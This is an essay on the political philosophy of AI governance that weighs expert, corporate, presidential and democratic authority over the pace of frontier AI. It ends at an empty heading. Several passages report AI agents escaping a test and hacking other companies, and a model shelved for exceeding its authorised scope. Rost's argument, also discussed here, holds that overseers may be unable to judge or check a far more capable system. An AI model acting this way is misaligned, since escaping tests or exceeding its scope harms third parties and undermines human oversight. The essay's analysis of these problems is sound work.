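Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at judging which. He denies that better judgement gives these people authority, and calls the inference the "expert/boss fallacy". He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor gets her right to operate mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. Estlund thinks knowledge alone cannot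 provide that basis, because other people may not accept that the ruler has the knowledge.

Suppose one religion is true and has implications for politics. Anyone who thinks that knowledge gives a right to rule must then accept that its believers may rule over everyone who doubts it. Few people would agree to this if the religion might not be their own.

Some doubts do not count, such as those of a racist who thinks his own race should rule. Estlund therefore requires that a justification for political power be acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. A view can be mistaken and still qualify. His examples of what disqualifies a view are being crazy or vicious, though he does not give a full list.

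A voter exam would have trouble meeting this requirement. In one of Brennan's examples, one candidate would help the economy but weaken civil liberties, and the other would do the reverse. An examiner who fails people for not knowing economics has assumed that economics matters in this election, and someone who cares mainly about civil liberties could reasonably object. On AI policy, examiners would have to decide whether voters need to know how engineers test models, how automation affects wages or how long patients wait for new drugs, and each choice would favour some priorities over others. The people who pass might also share a bias that nobody has detected. Estlund only has to show that a reasonable person could worry about such a bias, not that it exists.

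Brennan accepts Estlund's requirement and concedes that epistocracy seems to violate it. But he argues that universal suffrage violates the competence principle and that this is the greater injustice. His conclusion depends on whether it is worse to let careless people help choose everyone's rulers than to exclude people by a test they can reasonably reject.

Estlund's requirement may also count against democracy. Brennan is neither crazy nor vicious, and he rejects universal suffrage, so universal suffrage does not seem acceptable to all qualified points of view either. A defender can reply that equal votes rank nobody above anyone else, so they need less justification than unequal ones. This reply is plausible, but it makes the argument depend on equality as well as acceptability.

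Estlund objects to rule by experts because reasonable people can doubt who the experts are. An AI system could partly answer this objection if its record were so good that no reasonable person could doubt its forecasts. The objection would then no longer apply to questions of fact, but reasonable people could still doubt the system's judgement about which ends to pursue.

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, rejects epistocracy without relying on a special acceptability requirement. He thinks the only plausible case for obeying experts is that doing so makes up for your own unreliability. This case fails if you are similarly unreliable when you try to obey them. For example, a minister who cannot judge AI risks may be just as bad at judging which adviser, or which AI system, understands them.

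The critique *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's argument does not rule out every form of epistocracy, but offers a different reason why more expertise need not bring more authority. The available options may depend on who is choosing. Companies might obey a pause that parliament had voted for, but evade the same pause if a panel of experts imposed it. Parliament could then get a better result from its second-best option than the experts could from their best.

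### Why not toss a coin?

Even if knowledge gives nobody a right to rule, fairness does not seem to be all that matters. Tossing a coin between the minister's two policies, Fast and Slow, would be fair and much cheaper than holding a vote, but hardly anyone would accept government by coin toss. Estlund suggests that this is because we expect people's votes to lead to better decisions than chance would.

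In his own view, which he calls epistemic proceduralism, democratic decisions have authority because of the procedure that produces them. That procedure is more accurate than chance, and more accurate than any other procedure acceptable to all qualified points of view. A more accurate procedure may exist, but it has no authority if qualified people can reject it.

Estlund compares this to a jury trial. A jailer should not free a prisoner merely because he privately thinks the verdict was wrong, but he would have little reason to respect a verdict the court had reached by drawing lots. The general reliability of trials gives even mistaken verdicts some authority, within limits. Brennan, by contrast, uses juries to argue that a careless verdict does not bind the defendant, however well other juries perform.

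Suppose a parliament approves a launch after a debate in which most members confused two safety tests. Estlund could regard the vote as binding, but Brennan could not. Brennan's view is attractive when the mistake is this clear, but if every citizen may judge for herself whether a vote was competent, laws will bind only those who already agree with them. Legal systems avoid this problem by letting only a higher court overturn a verdict, and a country could similarly let a court send a launch decision back to parliament.

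### The jury theorem

Some democrats make a much stronger claim about voters' reliability, based on the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that voters face two options, one of which is correct, and that they choose independently, each with the same chance, above one-half, of being right. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

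With three voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 = 0.166 + 0.408 ≈ 0.575

The same calculation for larger groups gives these chances that the majority is right.

| Voters | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 55% |
| 101 | 58% | 84% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 99.9% |
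| 10,001 | 98% | over 99.9% |

Estlund writes that about 1,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time would almost certainly reach the right answer, but the table shows this is too optimistic. He is still sceptical of the theorem, because voters can easily do worse than chance. In a racist society, for example, most people may be wrong about every question that involves race. If each of 101 voters is right 45% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time.

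The assumption of independence is also a problem because, as Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems*, voters who see the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. One can restore independence by considering only cases with the same evidence, but when that evidence is misleading, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so the two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a more modest theorem, in which larger groups are more reliable but even huge groups remain fallible.

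Suppose the published tests of AI systems point voters in the right direction two times out of three, and each voter is right 65% of the time when the tests are helpful and 35% of the time when they are misleading. Each voter is still right 55% of the time overall, but a majority of 101 such voters is right only about 67% of the time, and adding voters cannot raise this above two-thirds. Citizens who all consulted the same AI system before voting could share its mistakes in this way, as could a panel of a hundred copies of one model.

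If voters differ in reliability, the most accurate voting rule gives more weight to the more reliable ones. For independent voters facing two equally likely options, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). This is about 0.20 for a citizen who is right 55% of the time and 4.60 for an AI system that is right 99% of the time, so the system's vote should count about 23 times as much as a citizen's. In a vote with 101 such citizens, the system's choice would win unless at least 62 of them opposed it. Someone who defends democracy only for its accuracy would therefore have to accept something like Mill's extra votes, with most of them going to the AI system.

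### The need for a correct answer

The theorem applies only if one of the options is correct. Some critics object that political choices express preferences, so there is no truth for a majority to find. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that this depends on what voters are asked. British voters asked whether they prefer to stay in the European Union report a preference, but if they are asked whether staying is better for Britain, their answers may be right or wrong. The 2016 referendum asked whether the country "should" remain, which people could read as either question.

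If supporters of the value claim argue that experts cannot choose between Fast and Slow because neither is correct, they cannot also recommend a referendum as a reliable way to find the correct one. The weaker version of the claim avoids this contradiction because it leaves open whether a correct balance of values exists. But to apply the theorem, its supporters would have to show that voters are more likely than not to find that balance, even though informed people arguing in good faith cannot agree on it.

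Majorities can still be reliable about some parts of a political decision. Patients may know better than a ministry whether a new AI triage system is keeping them from seeing a doctor. Even if neither Fast nor Slow is the best policy, other policies are clearly terrible, and a procedure can be better than chance at avoiding those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Amartya Sen's observation that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Sen attributes this to elections and newspapers, which give politicians a reason to respond to the poor. Estlund's theory requires only this kind of modest reliability.

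### Equality or results

The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends democracy without claiming that majorities find the right answers. He starts from the premises that everyone's interests matter equally and that people understand their own and one another's interests poorly and with bias. He adds that people have a fundamental interest in being able to see that others are treating them as equals. If a ruler says she has weighed everyone's interests equally, everyone else has to trust a judgement that is probably biased. If everyone has an equal vote, they can see for themselves that they are being treated as equals. The argument also limits what majorities may do, since a majority that took away a minority's votes would destroy the equality that justifies majority rule.

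The main difficulty for Christiano is that some groups may lose every vote. If the young and healthy always outvote the dying on how fast to develop medical AI, an equal vote may be little comfort to the dying.

Instrumentalists hold that only results can justify a way of governing. Richard Arneson argues that power over other people is justified only if it protects their interests or rights, so nobody has a basic right to a share of it. An instrumentalist can still support democracy, and there is evidence that votes protect people. After African Americans regained the vote in 1965, they secured many more benefits from the state. But instrumentalists support democracy only until something better is available, so if an AI system reliably produced better results, they should want it to govern.

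Christiano's argument may also allow more machine rule than it seems to. A minister who overrules everyone else places herself above them, but an AI system that governed everyone alike, with nobody controlling it, would not place any person above another. Christiano can reply that people could not see whether the system was weighing their interests equally. In practice, the people who build the system and choose its aims will also have had much more influence over it than others.

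### From "political" to "the people should decide"

People often assume, as Altman seemed to, that if a decision is political, the public should make it. By contrast, the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, argued in *Political Theology* (1922) that no rule can specify in advance what counts as an emergency or what to do in one, so the sovereign is whoever decides. This view, known as decisionism, leaves to a ruler whatever rules and reasons cannot settle. A president could use it today by declaring the race to build superintelligence an emergency and setting the pace alone.

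History gives reasons to fear this arrangement. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes the dictators whom ancient Rome appointed for at most six months. One of them, Cincinnatus, resolved a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once, but he lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he did not. Where such pressures weaken, emergency powers tend to expand and persist. This is a good argument against trusting a strong leader, but it concerns results and does not show that Schmitt misunderstood the conflict.

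Other methods can settle conflicts of value. Companies and governments could bargain over the pace of AI, although the result would favour whoever could hold out longest. If everyone had a veto, nobody could impose burdens on others without their consent, but the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock pointed out that reaching agreement would take a great deal of time and effort. Courts could decide whether a launch violates people's legal rights, but existing law may not cover the question.

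Markets work well when people want different things and can each buy what they want, such as a blunt chatbot or a polite one. They do not protect bystanders when someone uses a new model to help attack their hospital. Countries could each make their own rules for AI tutors, but not for a system whose failure would harm people everywhere.

de Fine Licht (2025), in *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance*, recommends a fair procedure, in which people deliberate and then vote, for conflicts between basic values. He rejects choosing at random, because it gives the people affected no justification. He applies his framework to an AI system that the Swedish Public Employment Service uses to help decide which jobseekers receive certain services. An applicant whom the service turns down can reasonably ask for reasons. But a judge or a conscientious official can also give reasons, so this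 requirement does not by itself lead to democracy.

Defenders of democracy also need the premise that members of a group have equal claims to a say. Christiano and the philosopher Peter Singer offer different arguments for it. Singer thinks anyone who insists on having his own way in a shared matter is in effect claiming to be its dictator. These claims cannot all succeed, and an equal vote for everyone is a fair compromise between them. Voters may then choose to leave some matters to courts or markets.

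The premise of equal claims is a moral one, and someone could accept the value claim but reject this premise. A value pluralist in particular might regard political equality as one good among several, and think a society could sometimes sacrifice it for safety.

### Who are the people?

Even if the people should decide, someone has to determine who counts as the people. The Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics' *Democracy* treats as separate questions which members of a political unit may take part, whether outsiders may also take part, and where the unit's boundaries should lie. Members cannot settle the boundaries by voting without first knowing who may vote.

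One answer is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. The political theorist Robert Goodin noticed that this is circular, because who is affected depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. He proposed including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which often means the whole world. That seems far too broad for most laws, but about right for launching an AI system that could kill or cure people everywhere.

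Some supporters of the principle would give more influence to people with more at stake. This seems fair, but someone would have to compare the stakes. A dying woman and a healthy child could both lose a great deal from the wrong launch date, and deciding who would lose more raises the same disputes about the value of extra years that divide the planners in Bostrom's model.

A rival principle gives a say only to those whom a law binds. It is much easier to apply, but it would exclude a Kenyan from an American vote on whether to launch an AI system that might kill her. She may have a claim to protection from such risks without having a claim to vote in American elections. Countries could provide that protection by agreeing not to launch such systems without one another's consent, but this would help her only if her government represented her.

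Future generations cannot vote, and if each future person's interests counted as one vote, they would outvote the living on everything. The decision also affects who will exist. If a launch killed everyone, no later generations would exist to be affected, so the principle, read strictly, would exclude them in the case where they seem to lose most.

Wales has a commissioner who advises public bodies on the interests of future generations. A trustee like this has to guess what people not yet born will want, so she too claims to speak for them partly because of her better judgement. Estlund's objection has less force if she can only advise or delay, and others make the final decision.

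### The legitimacy of AI rule

Ford (2020), in *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy*, would object to government by an AI system even if the right people chose it in a fair vote. He accepts AI in "mechanism", such as a sensor that measures a car's speed, but not in "policy", such as choosing which neighbourhoods the police should watch. He would even ban AI recommendations on policy, because officials will be tempted to accept them without thinking. Ford argues that only the governed are well placed to know their own interests, and that a system trained on past data will reflect those interests less well as they change. But a system that consulted citizens every week might follow their interests more closely than a parliament they elect every five years. Better technology could weaken Ford's argument about interests because it is about accuracy, but his complaint that an AI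 ruler would be unaccountable does not depend on accuracy.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) treats legitimacy as the widespread belief that those who govern do so rightfully. Abiri argues that a system can serve people well and still lack it. Social media gave people far greater reach, but many came to question why a few companies should make the rules for public speech. He wants institutions that people already recognise to make the rules for important AI systems, explain them in familiar forms, and give people an impartial way to challenge decisions. In one version, a public body would adopt and revise the constitution that a model follows. Participants in Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution had no such official role.

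People can believe power is rightful when it is not. Abiri cites research in China in which respondents regarded policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate when they had a legal form. An AI system that was good at persuasion might win people's acceptance without deserving it. His proposals would still help with the authority claim, because people who can help write and challenge the rules have some real power over the system.

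Rost asks whether they could keep that power over a system far more capable than they are. He considers a superintelligent system with a limited task, such as monitoring existential risks, which human institutions have the legal right to suspend or replace. He compares it with a central bank. Legislators who know less than the bank can still see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and replace her. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. But all the checks depend on legislators being able to judge how well the bank is doing, so they all fail if a system is so capable that its overseers cannot judge its performance.

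Rost's argument is also a problem for instrumentalists. To know that the system produces good results, people need a way to measure them that does not depend on the system. But people may be unable to check without the system whether the measure still captures what they care about, and the system may be able to influence the figures. Even if an instrumentalist is right that good results justify AI rule, there could then be no way of knowing whether the results were good.

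One objection is that Rost takes his standards from democratic theory, so an AI ruler was bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results, with central banks largely passing the test of accountability. This shows that the standards can be met, but not that they are the right ones for AI. His argument about measuring results is harder to dismiss, because it uses the instrumentalist's own standard.

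Rost may also exaggerate how little people would understand. A mathematician can often check a proof she could not have found, and a government could similarly require an AI system to give reasons that people can check. The example suggests that a system limited to reasons people can follow might keep much of its advantage, though Rost thinks it would lose it. Such checking works better for facts and logic than for conflicts of value.

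The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone has the uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master, for example, is still unfree. On this view, even a flawless AI system that everyone trusted would make people unfree if it governed them and they could not overrule it. A legal right to overrule it would not help if they lacked the practical ability to do so.

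Rost suggests confining such a system to areas where people can judge its results, and having several systems check one another. A government could follow the first suggestion for traffic lights by comparing cities that use the system with cities that do not. No such comparison is possible for the launch of a superintelligent system, because the launch would affect the whole world.

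## Company leaders and elected governments as deciders

In 2026, the leaders of a few companies made most of the important decisions about frontier AI. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites Stanford University's finding that industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025. In late 2025, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. A year later, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei was still asking for such a law.

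### Knowledge and speed

Companies know more about their systems than anyone else. CBS News reported that about 60 research teams at Anthropic were looking for threats, building safeguards or studying AI's effects on the economy. Logan Graham, who leads the team that stress-tests Claude, said that the capabilities a model needs to help make a biological weapon are usually the same ones it could use to help make vaccines. His colleagues are more likely than a legislator to find a safeguard that keeps a model from helping with weapons but still lets it help with vaccines.

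Companies can also act more quickly than political institutions, which Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. OpenAI, for example, could pause its own training without a hearing or a vote. Altman said it had to do so after its agents escaped a test and hacked other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

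But companies can share what they know. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI soon did too. Mowshowitz writes that the evaluators have not received everything this promise implied, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. That is understandable, but a company that keeps outsiders from learning about its models cannot fairly argue that it should decide because outsiders know too little.

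### Customers and bystanders

An opinion piece in Townhall, a conservative American outlet, argues that nobody should put inventions to a vote. It says voters tend to fear change and cannot picture what does not yet exist, so a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing. Companies answer to the market, which the piece calls a different form of democracy. On this view, people who use AI are already voting for it, regardless of what they tell pollsters.

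Customers consent to something when they buy a product, but an employee whose firm adopts Claude may have had no say, and about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses in late 2025. The companies that Claude hacked during testing had no say either. Even willing users choose only among the products on offer, and Daly points out that people can be free to pick from the options on a screen and still have very little influence over who decides which options appear. People can also use a technology and want limits on it, as many drivers want speed limits.

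The Townhall piece concedes that democracy belongs in decisions about "who holds power and how far that power reaches". If advanced AI gives its makers power over people who never bought it, this principle supports public control of the most consequential launches, even if ordinary products are left to the market.

Steven Boykey Sidley argues in the Daily Maverick, a South African outlet, that people should have a say in how a system that shapes billions of lives is governed. He thinks markets work badly here because it is hard to trace a change in someone's beliefs back to a model. He wants a vote, but admits he has no idea what the ballot paper should ask. This is a serious problem, since whoever writes the options can change the result, though voters can avoid it by electing a legislature to work out the options.

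### "Who elected you?"

In an interview on the CBS programme "60 Minutes", which aired in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025), Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and gave this as one reason for supporting regulation. Townhall misdates the interview to November 2026, when a clip of it was circulating online.

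Nobody elects the heads of car companies either, but few people mind because legislatures set the safety rules for cars. Amodei's admission matters because he was making the kind of decisions people usually expect public officials to make. It does not show that he made them badly. He also isn't a hypocrite for thinking he should not have this power while using it carefully until somebody else takes it over, but the longer he holds it, the more he should do to help them take it.

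Companies also have commercial interests. According to KTVU, Anthropic raised $81 billion on 19 November 2026 in the largest stock market debut on record. Its new shareholders will expect growth, although the Bulgarian outlet Actualno reported that the company had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests. In September, Altman said that safety rather than business pressure must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

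Leaders can be sincere about this and still be biased, because they know what they would lose from a delay when they judge whether it is necessary. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that sets it back, but says that at other times it does not.

### How much harm to accept

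In October 2026, Altman told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". He would not give up those benefits for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, because he expects people to do far more good than bad with AI. But he thinks the world should not accept the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, adds that Altman was also rejecting the idea of one laboratory holding the technology and sharing out the gains, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company's proposed rules would cover only frontier models.

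Altman's general point is hard to dispute. Every country accepts some road deaths because people want to drive. But legislatures also set speed limits, and courts make careless drivers pay the people they injure. Someone who loses her savings to an AI scam may have gained little from AI, so it is not enough that the total benefits exceed the total harm. Someone has to decide how much harm to accept and whether to compensate the people who suffer it.

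Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make this choice. Altman runs a company that decides which safeguards to put on its models, so his opinion partly determines how much harm other people will face. The objection would have less force if he were only giving his opinion, as any citizen may.

Liability is one way to restrain a company leader. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's proposal that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI regulation. A company that expects to pay for scams has a reason to prevent them. But it cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to avoid the worst cases. Mowshowitz and Amodei therefore both want regulation as well.

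### A changed pledge and a shelved model

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Tests can help show whether safeguards are adequate, but not whether a company without adequate safeguards should stop when its rivals are close behind.

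An invented example shows what the company had to judge. Suppose a careful developer's next model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 5% chance. If the two chances are independent and both companies continue, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9%

If the careful developer pauses, only the rival's 5% risk of disaster remains. If it continues, it adds its own 2% risk. Continuing therefore makes the world safer only if it lowers the rival's risk to below about 3.1%, because 1 − 0.98 × 0.969 is about 5%.

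Amodei believes Anthropic has this kind of influence. He says other companies copy its safety methods, and its models can help defend against AI that others build carelessly. The pause might also be worse than the example suggests if it made the rival more reckless. These are judgements about how particular people will behave, and the skill Berlin described would help with them. But even if continuing lowers the total risk, someone may think it wrong to impose a 2% risk on strangers to reduce a risk somebody else is imposing.

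A separate problem is that people who trusted the old pledge had no say in whether Anthropic kept it. A promise to pause is most useful when a company would lose a lot by pausing, which is also when it has the strongest reason to change its mind. Anthropic's leaders may have had good reasons for the change, but outsiders now have less cause to rely on any promise the company can revise alone. Amodei presents the company's newer measures, including its delay of the next model, as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

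OpenAI was more cautious in September, when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

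Testers could count how often the model exceeded its instructions, but someone still had to decide what rate was acceptable. OpenAI gave up some revenue by delaying the release, which is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the view that companies always put commercial interest first. Another incident like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, could have cost it even more. The public had no vote on the delay, and would have had none if OpenAI's leaders had accepted the failure rate and released the model.

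### Why the companies asked for help

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories a few days later, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

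Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down if that ever became necessary. People who disagree about the danger can therefore support the same request.

That September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei had become convinced of this because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and because he feared that a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that researchers could now use an extra year or two well.

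Under his three-part plan, companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Altman said he agreed on the need for pacing, and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right." According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither man endorsed the full plan.

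Company leaders could slow down at once, but they ask for government help. One possible reason is that they face what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all of them would do better if they all slowed down. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for one company.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
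| Company slows | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

The company prefers racing whatever the rival does, because racing gets it 4 points instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. Having evaluators confirm that the rival has slowed down does not change the company's preference. A law would change it if the penalty for racing reduced the company's payoff by more than one point.

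But suppose the company fears an accident so much that racing ahead of a slower rival is worth only 2.5 to it. It would then slow down if it were sure that the rival was slowing down too, and honest evaluators might be enough. If Amodei and Altman meant what they said in September, they may be in this second situation with each other, but they cannot assume that every competitor is. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation, because a single company that ignored the standards could endanger the public.

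### The only guardrail

An elected government can require every company in its territory to slow down. Citizens can vote that government out, but they cannot vote out company leaders such as Amodei or Altman. According to Actualno, for example, the Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. The election result doesn't show what voters think about the pace of AI, because the candidates differed on many other things.

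If elections give people the right to decide, President Donald Trump had a better claim than either of them to set the pace, and he rejected a slowdown. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He also said the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026).

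Someone who accepts the authority claim should take Trump's election seriously. Amodei's greater knowledge of AI did not entitle him to overrule a president. But voters elected Trump to an office with legal limits, and they did not approve everything he might do with it. A guardrail is useful because it works even when the driver makes a mistake. A president cannot protect the public from his own mistakes in this way, and his successor may be neither strong nor smart. Trump's remark comes close to Schmitt's decisionism because it leaves the public relying on one person's discretion.

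Austin describes how that discretion worked in practice. Trump warned frontier companies that if they slowed down, they could face the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had meanwhile opened an investigation into several of them. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, then joined the president's new task force for dealing with the industry while still investigating those companies. All this may have been legal, but a company that wanted to delay a model for safety could not easily know whether the government would praise or punish it.

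No president can set the pace for the whole world either. Alberto reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China. The US and Chinese governments have since taken a smaller step, an incident hotline, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline may help them respond to an accident, but it does not oblige either country to slow down.

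### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The agreement is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

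The accord may still be useful. For weeks, the companies had said that competition law was the biggest obstacle to working together on safety. A joint promise to delay new models could look like a cartel, because firms that agree to restrict what they sell often do so to raise prices. The accord approves regular meetings in which the companies set standards for safer systems. Austin compares this to a soft waiver of competition law but warns that the administration could still use the law against any cooperation it dislikes. Companies might therefore feel safe agreeing on how to test a model but not on how long to delay its release.

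OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also creating a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They modelled it on the American financial industry's self-regulator. Austin objects that the financial body works only because a government commission supervises it, and the new one has no such supervisor. Company experts could still write good technical standards. But if a standard required an expensive delay, the companies funding the body would decide whether to impose that expense on themselves.

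### Who may limit military uses

In early 2026, the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, the department labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

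The department argued that the law and elected officials should set the limits on military action, and that a private supplier should not have a veto. It also said it had no plans for the two uses Anthropic had ruled out. Its principle is sensible. A country would be in trouble if its army had to ask a chief executive for permission during a war, and the executive could refuse to support good operations as well as bad ones.

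Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions, but he argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight. He also thought that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology, because officials may lawfully buy scattered data and AI can assemble it into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Anthropic's staff are well placed to judge how reliable their models are, but they have no special expertise in how much privacy Americans should give up for security.

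The authority claim helps the department less than it may seem, because a company can refuse to take part in something without deciding it for others. If a printer turns down a government leaflet, the government can have it printed elsewhere. Similarly, the department could buy from another developer or build its own system. But only a few companies build frontier models, and the fewer alternatives the department has, the closer a refusal comes to a veto.

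The department was entitled to stop buying from Anthropic if it disliked the terms. Labelling a company a security risk for refusing to change a contract is harder to justify, because it may frighten other firms into accepting uses they think are wrong. Congress could settle much of the dispute by deciding whether to permit the two uses. A company that objected could still refuse to sell, but citizens would no longer depend mainly on that refusal for protection.

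### What the polls measure

Most Americans seem to favour more caution than their president. Austin cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% supported immediate federal regulation of AI, and 63% supported a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

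The pause covers both AI development and data centres, so someone who only wants to stop a data centre near her home might support it. At least 6% of respondents must have favoured the pause without favouring immediate federal regulation, although it is hard to see who besides the federal government could make every American developer stop. Perhaps they hoped the companies would pause voluntarily, or had not thought about how a pause would work.

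The Quinnipiac wording is better because it mentions a drawback, slower AI development, but it doesn't specify how much slower. It could mean a delay of two weeks or ten years. Someone could support independent standards and still oppose the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes before companies use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Pollsters would learn more by asking people to rank several delays, with estimates of the late treatments and lost income each might cause.

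Austin concludes that officials have replaced the public's preferences with their own. The polls partly support this. But voters elect representatives partly to study questions that voters have no time for, and a representative may have good reasons to go against a majority. She should then explain those reasons and risk losing her seat. When the president threatened companies that slow down, he showed the public his order of priorities but gave little argument for it.

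### Moving the decision to a regulator

The legislation Amodei proposed in November 2026 would take many of these decisions away from the companies. It would apply only to frontier developers, who would have to assess a new model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, and before they release it. Regulators could block any of these steps if the risk was unacceptable. They would have to follow clear procedures (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026), so companies would be more certain than they are now about what the government will punish. States could set stricter rules in most areas.

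A regulator would depend heavily on information from the companies. Mowshowitz asks who would audit their risk reports and decide whether they were good enough. He thinks a company could formally comply without revealing much, and complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law while keeping another as its real policy. Regulators can also come to share the industry's outlook, especially if they hope to work in it later. Evaluators embedded in the companies would help regulators get better information, but they too could come to share that outlook.

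The proposal might also benefit Anthropic. If every company has to wait the same number of days between models, the leading company will find it easier to stay ahead. This is a reason to examine the details closely, but not to reject the proposal, since a rule can benefit both the public and the company that proposed it.

Diario TI notes that Amodei would let a qualified agency set the capability levels at which a model needs stronger safety measures, but suggests no figures himself. The agency's staff could estimate how dangerous a model is at each level. They would also have to decide how much danger is unacceptable, which Altman and Amodei now decide for their own companies. Congress could make that decision itself by writing into the law how much worse it considers a missed danger than a false alarm, but its members would first have to agree.

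## Citizens' assemblies and the division of work with experts

Congress can write a level of acceptable danger into law only if enough members agree on one, and it would need two-thirds of both houses to override a presidential veto. Some political theorists would instead put the question to a citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and recommend or decide. By November 2021 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 such assemblies on subjects from drug policy to abortion, according to DemocracyNext's *AI governance*. Most only advised the authorities that had set them up.

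### Landemore and Tang's proposal

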